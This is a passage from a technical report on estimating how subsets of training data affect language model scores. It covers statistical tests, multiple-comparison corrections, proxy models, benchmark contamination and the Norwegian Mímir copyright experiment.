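This leaves open whether removing books from the full mixture does any harm. The averages are large mainly because of the combinations without web pages, which don't matter to a developer who already has web pages. A regression on the same eight scores can estimate the removal effect, but its answer depends on which interactions it includes:

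| Terms in the regression | Estimated removal effect of books | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average effects only | 9.75 | 0.71 |
| Average effects and pairwise interactions | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| All interactions | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The estimate in the first row is precise because the regression assumes that books have the same effect in every combination. Without that assumption, the estimate moves close to the truth, but its standard error rises to that of a two-model comparison. A regression with all interactions uses only the two scores from that comparison.

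A researcher who wants to measure the effect of removing books should instead split the eight runs evenly, with four on the full mixture and four on the mixture without books. The standard error is again 0.71, but the effect is now 2 points, so the p-value with a known σ is 0.005.

Testing a regression coefficient also requires an estimate of the noise. Eight runs, one per setting, can't provide that estimate if the regression includes every interaction, because it then fits all the scores exactly. Repeating each setting with a different seed solves this. Sengupta's experiment on model ingredients used two seeds for each of its 16 settings, which leaves 16 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise.

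### Tests for Shapley values

A subset can have a Shapley value of zero and still change the score, because gains in some combinations can cancel losses in others. The t-test on an average effect tests only whether that average is zero. A permutation test that swaps the scores with and without a subset, holding the other data fixed, has a stricter null hypothesis, that the subset never changes the score. The invented example has only four such pairs of scores, so with one run per combination the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2/16, or 0.125.

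Statisticians have developed tests for Shapley values, but mostly for other kinds of uncertainty. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) gives confidence intervals for how much variance each variable in a regression explains, and a test of whether two variables' Shapley values differ. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a test of "no importance" for variables that might predict who benefits from a treatment. In both papers, the players are columns of a dataset rather than bodies of text.

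When the players are datasets, their contents can be random as well. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) notes that a data point's Shapley value depends on which other data are in the sample, and defines a version that depends only on the underlying distribution. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) gives formulas and estimators for the mean and variance of a player's value when the datasets are random samples, though this variance doesn't matter for a fixed archive.

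Estimating a Shapley value from a random selection of orders adds a third source of error. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) states that an estimate will be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of sampled orders is at least

r² × log(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where r is the range of the subset's gains. For books, r is 18 − 2 = 16. Getting within 1 point with 95% probability would take 473 sampled orders by this formula, although the example has only six different orders. The bound has to cover the worst possible distribution of gains, so with few subsets it is better to calculate every order. Even then, the noise from seeds remains, and the variance formula above is the way to include it.

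With many owners, each value may be too small to detect. Under the (log I)/I rule of Tamine and colleagues, where I is the number of owners, an estimate with a constant error of 0.1 points eventually becomes useless as the number of owners grows. Their guarantee for random orders ensures that the relative error keeps shrinking only if the number of orders grows faster than (I/log I)², which is about 21,000 for 1,000 owners. That guarantee assumes the worst case, and the error fell faster in their simulation.

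### Eight removals at once

A researcher who tests eight subsets that contribute nothing, each at the 5% level, has a 34% chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. *Holm's procedure* limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The 5% limit holds even if the tests are dependent.

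The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Controlling it is less strict and suits a first search through many subsets. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the results with the k smallest p-values as significant. *evalci* applies either correction to every comparison, including those the user might not have planned to report.

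*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives a ± figure for each score, so all eight removals can be tested. The model trained on every domain scored 14.4 ± 1.6, and the one trained without multilingual data scored 8.3 ± 2.3. If the ± figures are standard errors, the gap of 6.1 has a standard error of √(1.6² + 2.3²), or 2.8.

| Domain removed | Removal effect | Standard error | p | Holm's threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
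|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 6.1 | 2.8 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| NLP tasks | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.24 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Safety | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| Instruction following | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Science | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.37 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Mathematics | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.53 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| General | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.63 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Code | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.94 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

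No contribution differs significantly from zero under either procedure. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value, 0.03 for multilingual data, by eight, which gives about 0.24. The uncorrected value could be used if the researchers had predicted that multilingual data would matter most, but the study mentions no such prediction.

All eight effects are positive, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the effects were independent, because each is a difference from the same full-mixture model. If the domains made no difference and all nine scores were equally noisy, the full-mixture model would still score highest one time in nine, which would make all eight effects positive. If the eight signs were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256.

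Even these p-values are probably too small, because the ± figures, which the table's caption doesn't define, seem to leave out the variation between training runs. In the table's other column, the model trained without safety data both notices and names the injected concept in 7.0 ± 1.1% of trials. That 1.1% matches the binomial standard error for 500 trials, √(0.07 × 0.93/500). The other rates for models with a domain removed fit 500 trials equally well. So the ± apparently describes how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the trials on the same trained model. If training also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points per model, the standard error of the largest effect rises from 2.8 to 4.0 points, and its p-value rises to 0.13 before any correction.

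### Knockoffs

To control false discoveries among thousands of data sources, Lin and colleagues add a *knockoff* of each source to their LASSO regression. A knockoff is a column of made-up inclusion records, drawn with the same probabilities as the real ones. It did not affect which data any model trained on, so any effect the regression assigns to it is due to chance.

They then calculate, for each source n,

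Wₙ = max(βₙ, 0) − max(βₙ′, 0),

where βₙ is the source's coefficient and βₙ′ is its knockoff's. If a source has no effect, its coefficient and its knockoff's are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are false. If 20 sources have W of at least 0.3 and one has W of −0.3 or less, about 1 in 20 of the selected sources is probably a false discovery. The method uses the lowest threshold at which this ratio is within the chosen limit, q.

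In experiments with planted misleading examples, where the right answer was known, 95% to 100% of the sources the method selected were planted ones. Precision was less consistent without the knockoffs. Because W ignores negative coefficients, the method as written tests only for sources that raise the score. It also assumes that a source without an effect is independent of the score, given the other sources and the inclusion probability.

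It is a poor fit for a handful of broad categories. The guarantee limits the average of

false discoveries / (all discoveries + 1/q)

to q. With q = 0.1, the denominator includes an extra 10. A method that always selected exactly one subset, and always the wrong one, would have an average of 1/11 and satisfy the guarantee. For eight domains of preference data, Holm's procedure is simpler and promises more.

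### Significant estimates are too large

Suppose many researchers each measure the removal effect of books with one run per mixture. The true effect is 2 points and the standard error is 1.41, so an estimate is significantly positive only if it exceeds 2.77. About 29% of the researchers would get such a result, and their estimates would average 3.7 points. If these were the only results published, readers would think the effect was nearly twice its true size. With four runs per mixture, 81% would get a significant result and their estimates would average 2.2 points, so higher power removes most of the exaggeration.

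The largest of several estimates also tends to be too high, whether or not anyone runs a test, so the 6.1 points for multilingual data are probably an overestimate. Yu and colleagues compared several versions of their tool by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version's output. They kept the version with the highest score, 0.2735; the others scored between 0.2542 and 0.2660. They then used that score in the main comparison with other methods, where it likely overstates the tool's performance somewhat. Their five-seed comparison at the smaller size doesn't have this problem, because they didn't use those scores to choose the version.

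The best-scoring variant sometimes wins almost entirely by luck. Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. On several measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. The remedy is to retrain the winner with new seeds and report only the new scores.

### When the result is not significant

The p-value of 0.16 for books doesn't show that books contribute nothing. In the invented example they contribute 2 points, but the experiment was too small to detect this. Knopov and Shvai argue that researchers often mistake an undetected difference for no difference when they describe a new method as "on par" with an old one after two or three runs.

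To support a claim of no effect, a researcher can reverse the hypotheses in an *equivalence test*. This requires a margin δ, chosen before the experiment, below which a difference would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is now that the effect is at least δ in one direction or the other. The researcher runs one test against an effect of −δ or lower and another against an effect of δ or higher, each at the 5% level, and claims equivalence only if both reject. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. (It is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail.)

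For 80% power when the true effect is exactly zero, the number of runs per mixture is about

n = 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.28)² / δ².

With σ = 1 and a margin of 1 point, each mixture needs 18 runs. With σ = 0.3 and a margin of 0.5 points, the formula gives seven runs, or eight after allowing for the uncertainty in σ. Knopov and Shvai advise against relying on the formula for fewer than five runs.

They developed the method after a similar experiment had failed. Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, by measuring how well the model distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 was inconclusive (p = 0.33). Simulations based on the observed variation showed that two runs per training method would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time.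 Reaching 80% power would take twelve runs per training method, even if the two were identical.

The figure of twelve is very uncertain because it relies on a standard deviation from four runs. The 95% interval for the required number ran from 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with the variance estimate from a pilot experiment too often leads to an experiment that is too small, and that using an upper confidence limit for the variance is safer.

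Equivalence tests can also bound the near-zero effects in published ablations. Fan and colleagues found that removing opted-out websites had a measured effect of −0.3 points. They trained only one model on each dataset, so an estimate of the run-to-run noise has to come from other studies. If its standard deviation is 0.3 points, the 90% interval for the effect is −1.0 to 0.4, which just fits within a margin of 1 point. A developer who only wants to avoid losing performance needs only the upper limit, which is about 0.6 points even if the standard deviation is 0.4.

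## Whether the estimate holds for larger models and other benchmarks

The upper limit of 0.6 points on the drop in benchmark scores from removing opted-out websites applies to models with 1.5 billion parameters and to particular benchmarks. Reflection's Beam is much larger, with 501 billion parameters. Most estimates of what a subset contributes come from *proxy models*, small models that researchers train to predict how a choice of data would affect a large one. Training a proxy with more seeds makes the estimate for the proxy more precise, but doesn't reduce the difference between the proxy's value and the large model's.

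### Ranking datasets with small models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how often results from small proxy models correctly identify the better training data for a larger model. They assembled 25 training sets and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds. For all 300 pairs of training sets, they checked whether the set that gave the small models a higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks also did so for the billion-parameter models.

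Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for the largest models in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the size, and the 150-million-parameter models needed only about 2% as much compute as the largest. Magnusson and colleagues also fitted a curve to results from several small sizes and extended it to the large one. None of the eight versions of this method did better than ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute.

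An accuracy of 80% does not guarantee that the top-ranked dataset is a good one. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), which reanalyzes these models, points out that a ranking with the worst dataset first and all the others in the correct order gets only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong. That ranking's accuracy would be 92%, higher than at any of the small sizes, but a team that used it to choose a dataset would lose 7.6 points by training on the worst one instead of the best.

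Only a few of the 300 pairs compare a training set with the same set minus some of its data. The 25 training sets include Dolma, a mixed collection, and versions of it without code, without code and mathematics, without Reddit posts, and without a set of instruction data called Flan. Most other pairs compare different web collections or different filters. Removing one subset may change the score less than switching collections does, so proxies could well be right less often about removals.

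How accurately small models rank datasets also depends on the benchmark. The small models ranked datasets reliably on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, but hardly ever did better than chance on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. *Signal and Noise* reports a correlation of 0.79 between a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio and the accuracy of small models' rankings on it.

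Studies of mixing proportions are more encouraging. *Domain2Vec* (2025) mixed two datasets in different proportions and found that the ranking of the mixtures by loss on any one test text was almost the same for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted a regression to results from 512 models with 1 million parameters, each trained on a different mixture. Even without interaction terms, the regression predicted most of the ranking at 60 million and 1 billion parameters, although the result at 1 billion is less certain because it comes from only 64 mixtures. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) used models with fewer than a billion parameters to predict the best mixture for one with 8 billion, and *MergeMix* (2026) successfully reused a mixture chosen on an 8-billion-parameter model for one twice the size.

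Some of these mixtures differ greatly, so they are easier to rank than two mixtures that differ only by one small subset. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also warns that very small proxies become inaccurate for mathematics and code because they are trained too little.

### Why the order can change with size

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, calls the assumption that large models rank mixtures as small ones do "rank invariance". Whether it holds depends on how the data affects the relationship between loss and model size. A common approximation, for a model with N parameters, is

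L(N) = E + A/N^α,

where E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and the second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size. If the data affects only E, removing a subset changes the loss by the same amount at every size. If it also affects A, the order can reverse.

For example, suppose that α is 0.3, N is in millions, and the other values are E = 2.00 and A = 6.0 with books, and E = 2.05 and A = 5.6 without them:

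| Parameters | Loss with books | Loss without books | Increase in loss from removing books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.507 | 3.457 | −0.050 |
| 1 billion | 2.755 | 2.755 | 0.000 |
| 10 billion | 2.379 | 2.403 | 0.025 |

Researchers who tested only a proxy with 100 million parameters would decide to leave the books out, and repeating the experiment with more seeds would make them more confident in the wrong decision. Testing proxies of several sizes would at least show them that the harm from books shrinks as the proxy gets larger.

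Repeating data can cause real reversals between model sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) trained models on text derived from Wikipedia and found that 36 passes gave a lower loss than 24 at 35 million parameters, but at 80 million the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 passes. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that larger models extract more from a limited amount of data, so a small proxy model may undervalue a small specialised subset.

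### The same settings for every dataset

Researchers normally train all their proxies with the same settings so that only the data differs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, show that the choice of settings can determine which dataset performs better. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, and on a version with stricter removal of repetitive text. DCLM gave a better loss and a better average score on five benchmarks at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version was better on both measures at a slightly higher rate.

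Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the test loss by about

−ηa + η²b/2.

Here a measures how well the dataset's gradient aligns with the test text's gradient, and b measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose dataset X has a = 1 and b = 10, and dataset Y has a = 0.8 and b = 5. At a learning rate of 0.05, X lowers the loss by 0.038 and Y by 0.034. At 0.1, X lowers it by 0.050 and Y by 0.055.

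Developers tune the settings of a large run to its data, so Wang and colleagues argue that each dataset should be judged at the settings that work best for it. In this report's notation, that replaces v(S) with the highest v(S) over all settings the developer could use. Tuning every proxy takes a lot of compute, so they propose training the proxies at a very low learning rate, usually between 0.000001 and 0.00001, compared with a common rate of 0.0003 for models this small.

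They tested this on 23 datasets, including six versions of the Pile with one domain missing, and tuned the large models separately for each dataset. When the proxies were trained at standard learning rates, their rank correlation with the tuned large models was below 0.75. At low rates, it was above 0.92 for all three proxy designs. Longpre and colleagues removed domains from the Pile in much the same way, so the result applies directly to ablations.

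The one-step formula explains why rankings are stable at low learning rates, but it doesn't guarantee that they match the tuned rankings. In the example, X lowers the loss more at every low rate. But the best rate is 0.1 for X and 0.16 for Y, and at those rates Y lowers the loss more, by 0.064 compared with 0.050. Wang and colleagues prove that low-rate rankings are right for a simplified kind of network, if it is wide enough. For language models, the evidence for their method comes from experiments, which used models of up to 1 billion parameters and never repeated any data.

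### Subsets that do nothing until the model is large enough

A proxy can also miss a contribution completely. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into educational web pages and tested whether models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace. A 70-million-parameter model given 320,000 biographies learned almost nothing from them when they made up 25% or less of the training text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. In another test, a 410-million-parameter model given four times as many biographies scored near zero when they made up 30% of the text, and 80% when they made up 40%.

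With biographies making up 20% of the training data, the smaller model still scored near zero after Gu and colleagues extended its training from 32 billion to 512 billion tokens. By then, it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by using its capacity to learn general patterns in web text. A larger model has already learned the most useful of these patterns, so it can lower its loss more by memorising rare facts. The theory predicts that a fact must make up at least a certain fraction of the training text to be learned, and that this fraction falls as a power of model size. In their experiment the exponent was about −1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. They found a similar pattern with real facts in three families of public models, using Wikipedia page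 views to estimate how common each fact was.

This can produce very misleading removal effects. In one test with a 410-million-parameter model, removing almost half of the biographies and repeating the rest more often raised accuracy from near zero to 39.8%. This makes the removed biographies seem harmful, even though a larger model could have learned all of them. The new text's share of the data matters too. A trial like Reflection's, in which new text makes up half of the data, can lift facts above a threshold that they would not reach if that text were 2% of the final mixture.

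The thresholds are probably less abrupt for real subsets of the training data. Wikipedia contains common and rare facts, each with its own threshold in model size, so its total contribution may grow smoothly as models get larger, even if they learn each fact suddenly.

### One removal, several benchmarks

The contribution of a subset also depends on what the benchmark tests. In the experiment from *MixtureVitae*, removing the Instructions subset reduced the GSM8K score to nearly zero, while removing web text lowered it much less. The results are different on MBPP, which asks for short computer programs, and IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit.

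| Benchmark | Full mixture | Removal effect of web text | Removal effect of Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47 | 6 | 44 |
| MBPP | 34 | 1 | 20 |
| IF-Eval | 14 | −4 | −5 |
| Mean of the three | 31.7 | 1.0 | 19.7 |

Oddly, the model trained without instruction data followed instructions slightly better. The difference could be noise, but there is certainly no sign of the large benefit that the subset's name suggests. (The means here come from the three scores; the averages printed in the paper don't match them.)

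A single benchmark can dominate an average. If GSM8K were one of eleven benchmarks and scores on the other ten didn't change, removing Instructions would still lower the average by 4 points. Rescaling each benchmark by how much its scores usually vary would reduce this effect, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each ability deserves.

The weights can reverse a ranking. In the Pile study, removing biomedical papers lowered the biomedical score by 5.8 and the web score by 3.0, while removing books lowered them by 0 and 6.3. If biomedical questions get a weight w and web questions the rest, the papers matter more when

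5.8w + 3.0(1 − w) > 6.3(1 − w),

which is true when w is above 0.36. A publisher of novels and a publisher of medical journals would each have a reason to argue about the choice of benchmarks. *Domain2Vec* found the same dependence for loss, with the best mixture differing greatly from one test text to another.

### Why did the mathematics score fall?

The 44-point fall on GSM8K could mean that the Instructions subset teaches mathematical reasoning. There are at least three other explanations, and researchers can test for each of them:

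| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The subset contains test questions | Drop the matching questions, or retrain without the matching documents |
| It teaches the format of the answers | Ask the same questions in another format |
| It contains practice problems much like the test | Give every model the same practice, then compare them again |
| It teaches a more general skill | See whether the gap remains after the other tests, and on unfamiliar kinds of problem |

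*MixtureVitae* checked for leaked test questions by searching for 13-word sequences that a question shares with the training data, ignoring very common words. Dropping the 84 of 1,319 GSM8K questions that had a match changed the score of a model trained on 300 billion tokens from 0.53 to 0.54. Dropping about a third of the MBPP questions left its score at 0.38. Training a model without the three sources responsible for about 90% of the documents that matched MMLU hardly changed the MMLU score.

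Verbatim copies of the test therefore don't explain the result, but reworded copies might. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a search for matching strings can miss paraphrased questions and datasets derived from a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check that looks for exact matches and near-duplicates and also compares meaning. This check is practical for the paper's 1,535 training tasks but much harder for hundreds of millions of documents. Outsiders can't check most models at all. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most developers publish no figures on overlap between training and test data.

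Practice is a more likely explanation than leaks. The Instructions subset includes the official GSM8K training problems, which are legitimate training data but closely resemble the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how much such preparation matters in 56 public models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. With the same pretraining compute, models released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. After the researchers trained every model on the same practice questions, about 100,000 for multiple choice and 600,000 for mathematics, these gaps became small and statistically insignificant.

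Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested whether newer models' advantage on MMLU came from the question format or from leaked questions. In the multiple-choice format, a model reads all the options and picks a letter. In the *cloze* format, it reads only the question, and the option it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. On ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format, newer models had no advantage. A large gap appeared when the researchers asked the same questions as multiple choice, and the gap on MMLU disappeared when they switched it to cloze. If newer models had simply memorised the MMLU questions, they should have kept some advantage in either format.

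MetaMathQA, one of the two mathematics datasets they used for practice, is also in *MixtureVitae*'s Instructions subset. Removing the subset therefore removed the kind of data they use to prepare models for this benchmark. Giving all three *MixtureVitae* models the same practice would show how much of the 44-point gap the practice can close.

But a closed gap would not prove that the subset taught only test technique. The practice problems might teach the other models the same real mathematics. In terms of the earlier notation, adding practice data T changes the removal effect from v(full) − v(full without i) to

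v(full with T) − v(full without i, with T).

If i and T overlap, the second difference will be small even when both teach something useful. That difference is the right measure for a developer who plans to use T anyway, but it doesn't measure everything the model learned from i.

A 2026 follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar pattern using reinforcement learning instead of practice questions. Fine-tuned models began 27 points ahead of their base models on average, but the lead almost disappeared once both had adapted to the task. Models trained on the outputs of a much stronger model kept an advantage, which suggests the method doesn't erase every real difference in ability.

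### Floors, ceilings and loss

On many benchmarks, weak models all score near the same minimum, and GSM8K is an extreme case. In the *MixtureVitae* comparison, models with 1.7 billion parameters scored between 0.02 and 0.03 after training on any of several web datasets, and still scored 0.03 after a trillion tokens of two of them. Removing a useful subset from one of these datasets could hardly lower the score. Similarly, if a model trained on all the data answers nearly every question correctly, it may still do so after a useful subset is removed.

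The size of an effect changes between these extremes as well. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test follows

25 + 75/(1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the model's underlying ability. A subset that raises x by 0.5 adds 0.8 points if x starts at −4, 9.3 points if it starts at −0.25, and 0.8 points if it starts at 3.5. A subset may therefore appear to contribute more to a large model only because the large model is on the steep part of the curve.

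The curve can also create interactions in accuracy between subsets whose effects on ability simply add up. If x starts at −4 and each of two subsets raises it by 2, either one alone increases accuracy by 7.6 points, and both together increase it by 36.2, which is 21 points more than the sum of the separate increases.

A continuous measure can help when small models score near the floor, because the probability a model assigns to the right answer may rise long before the model starts choosing it. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by this probability on two programming benchmarks, the resulting ranking of datasets matched the large models' accuracy ranking in about 80% of pairs, up from little better than chance. On two mathematics benchmarks, the change made little difference unless the large models were also scored by probability, which is easier to predict but may not be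 what the developer wants to know.

Accuracy became the better predictor near the size of the large model. One reason may be that text about a benchmark's subject can make every option more probable, including the wrong ones. A subset could then lower the loss on correct answers without helping the model choose between options. Changing the measure doesn't remove every threshold. Gu and colleagues saw sudden changes in loss, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp rise on MMLU when they used a continuous score.

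Changing a benchmark's question format sometimes reveals an effect that a briefly trained proxy would otherwise miss. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when one model learned to recall facts in different formats. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but needed 868,000 for negated multiple-choice questions. A researcher who removed a source of facts from a briefly trained proxy's data might see a clear loss on sentence completion and no change on negated multiple-choice questions.

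Practice before testing also allows smaller models to score above chance. On MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that models normally begin to do so at about the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about the compute used for the 410-million-parameter version. A small proxy model may therefore show a subset's contribution if every model gets the same practice first, though the practice may also remove some of the difference that the subset made.

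### What is left after fine-tuning

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. Further training can shrink a gap between two models, as the practice experiments show, but it can also reveal one. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) cites experiments in which high-quality pretraining data gave models abilities that became visible only after later training. In the same work, larger fine-tuning sets removed some of the benefit. Removing a subset may therefore change the released model's benchmark score but not the pretrained model's, or the reverse.

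Some differences caused by pretraining data survive later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that saw either web text or safety-related text at the end of pretraining, then received the same fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences. For a billion-parameter Pythia model, safety scores fell by an average of 25.3 points with the web text and 10.5 with the safety text. The two versions already had different scores after the first stage of fine-tuning, so this comparison is less well controlled than the study's main one, which used Olmo models and found a difference in the same direction. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites other studies in which removing behaviour learned in pretraining through later training was harder than the reverse.

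For a released model, the most relevant ablation therefore applies the same later training to both versions before testing them. If the developer would tune that training separately for each version, Wang and colleagues' argument also applies, because identical fine-tuning settings could favour one version. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can try several settings on each pretrained model. They still need separate pretraining runs to measure how much the result varies from seed to seed.

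## A worked case: copyrighted books and newspapers in Norwegian models

In November 2023, Norwegian rights-holders demanded payment for the use of their work to train generative AI. The government wanted evidence for the negotiations, so it asked the National Library to measure how much copyrighted text improves a language model. The library set up the Mímir project with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in January 2024, and the final report was due on 1 July. *The Mímir Project* (National Library of Norway, 2024) explains that this left six months to collect the text, build the tests, train the models and interpret the results.

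### Seventeen models

The team built two collections of text. *Base* has 40.1 billion words, mostly web pages, plus code, government documents, and books and newspapers that were out of copyright or covered by older agreements. *Extended* has 82.1 billion words, including 18.1 billion from copyrighted books and 9.1 billion from copyrighted newspapers.

De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, describe how the team trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each, using 270,000 GPU-hours:

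- Four core models trained for 64,000 steps of about 2.5 million words. Two of them, one on base and one on extended, started from random parameters ("from scratch"). The other two started from the parameters of Mistral 7B, an existing open model trained mostly on English ("warm start").
- Nine subset models started from the finished base model and trained for another 10,000 steps on copyrighted text only, such as newspapers or fiction.
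- Four instruction models were the core models after further training on nearly 5,000 example instructions.

The team tested the models on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills such as translation and world knowledge. Each skill is scored from 0 to 100, and the total score is the sum of the nine. The base model trained from scratch scored 414.0 and the extended one scored 441.8, a gain of 6.73%. The average skill score rose by 3.1 points, from 46.0 to 49.1.

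This table gives the gains of the nine subset models, calculated from the published scores. The number of passes is calculated assuming 25 billion words of extra training.

| Text in the extra 10,000 steps | Words (billions) | Passes | Gain over base | Gain in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction and newspapers | 20.3 | 1.2 | 27.0 | 6.52 |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | 2.8 | 26.4 | 6.37 |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | 1.1 | 22.8 | 5.51 |
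| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | 1.0 | 21.7 | 5.23 |
| Books originally in Norwegian | 13.4 | 1.9 | 13.9 | 3.36 |
| Nonfiction | 12.4 | 2.0 | 13.4 | 3.24 |
| All books | 18.1 | 1.4 | 13.3 | 3.22 |
| Translated books | 4.7 | 5.3 | −4.4 | −1.07 |
| Fiction | 5.3 | 4.7 | −5.8 | −1.40 |

De la Rosa and colleagues give the gain for nonfiction as 3.22%, which is the figure for all books, though the difference between the two figures is trivial. They also write that fiction was the only addition that lowered the score, but their scores show that translated books lowered it too.

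The fiction model produced the most varied text of the nine models but did worst on the Norwegian-language skill, which covers commas, grammar correction, and idioms. The team calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian novelist, who uses very few full stops.

### The missing control

The base and extended models differ in more than the copyrighted text. Of the 42 billion words that extended adds, about 15 billion are web pages, code, Wikipedia and other freely available text. The team added foreign-language text to keep the balance between languages as the amount of Norwegian grew. Both models were also trained for the same number of steps, so the base model went over its text about four times and the extended model about twice. The paper gives three and two passes, but this doesn't fit with extended being twice the size of base. Some of the 6.73% may come from fresher web text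 rather than books and newspapers.

Each subset model was trained for 16% more steps than the base model, and over those steps the learning rate fell from the base model's final value to a tenth of it. The experiments with code showed that such a final stage can raise scores considerably. None of the 17 models was trained for the same 10,000 extra steps on base data, so the gains in the table combine the effect of the text with the effect of longer training.

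The scores suggest that the nine models have something in common besides the subjects of their texts. All nine beat the base model on sentiment analysis, Norwegian language, and variation and readability, but did worse on reading comprehension and summarisation. It is hard to see why newspapers, translated novels and nonfiction would all have the same effects. The extended model, which had the same books and newspapers mixed in from the start, beat the base model on both reading comprehension and summarisation.

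Extra training or the language of the text could explain the pattern. The base data includes Swedish, Danish, Icelandic, English and code, while the subsets come from Norwegian publishers, so ten thousand more steps on almost any Norwegian prose might improve a model's Norwegian. The base model, against which all nine are compared, may also have scored low on some skills and high on others by chance.

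Two more models would have helped a lot as controls, one trained further on the full base mixture and the other on the freely available Norwegian text in it. The subset models took between 4,800 and 9,100 GPU-hours each, so each control would have used about 2% or 3% of the project's compute.

Without these controls, the differences between subsets are more informative than the gains themselves. Suppose that 10,000 more steps on base data would have raised the score by 3%. The gain from newspapers would then fall from about 6.4% to 3.4%, nonfiction would add almost nothing, and fiction would lower the score by 4.4%. But the nonfiction model would still be 19.2 points ahead of the fiction model, because both had the same amount of extra training.

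Even that comparison is flawed, because the fiction model trained on its text nearly five times and the nonfiction model only twice. Fiction and translated books are the smallest and most repeated subsets, and the only two that lowered the score. The National Library of Norway acknowledges that the results might have been different if the team had shrunk the large subsets instead of repeating the small ones. Training on 5.3 billion words of nonfiction, repeated as often as the fiction, would directly test whether repetition matters.

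The team also describes a better design, which is to remove each subset from the extended data and train from scratch. Comparing the two approaches would take about five times as much compute.

The project did make one removal of this kind, for legal reasons. After seeing the results, some rights-holders demanded a new interpretation of older agreements that had allowed the library to use their newspapers. The team therefore removed about a billion words of newspaper text from the base data and trained new models that it could release. De la Rosa and colleagues report that these were "on par" with the originals. The test is small, since it removed only 2.5% of the base data and left more than two billion words of other newspaper text. Still, a developer who wants to know how much performance would drop without a few newspapers will learn more from this result than from the 6.37%.

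### Adding up books and newspapers

If the effects of subsets added up, nonfiction and newspapers together would gain 3.22 + 6.37 = 9.59%, but the model trained on both gained only 6.52%. At first sight, the shortfall looks like overlap, as with web pages and books in the invented example.

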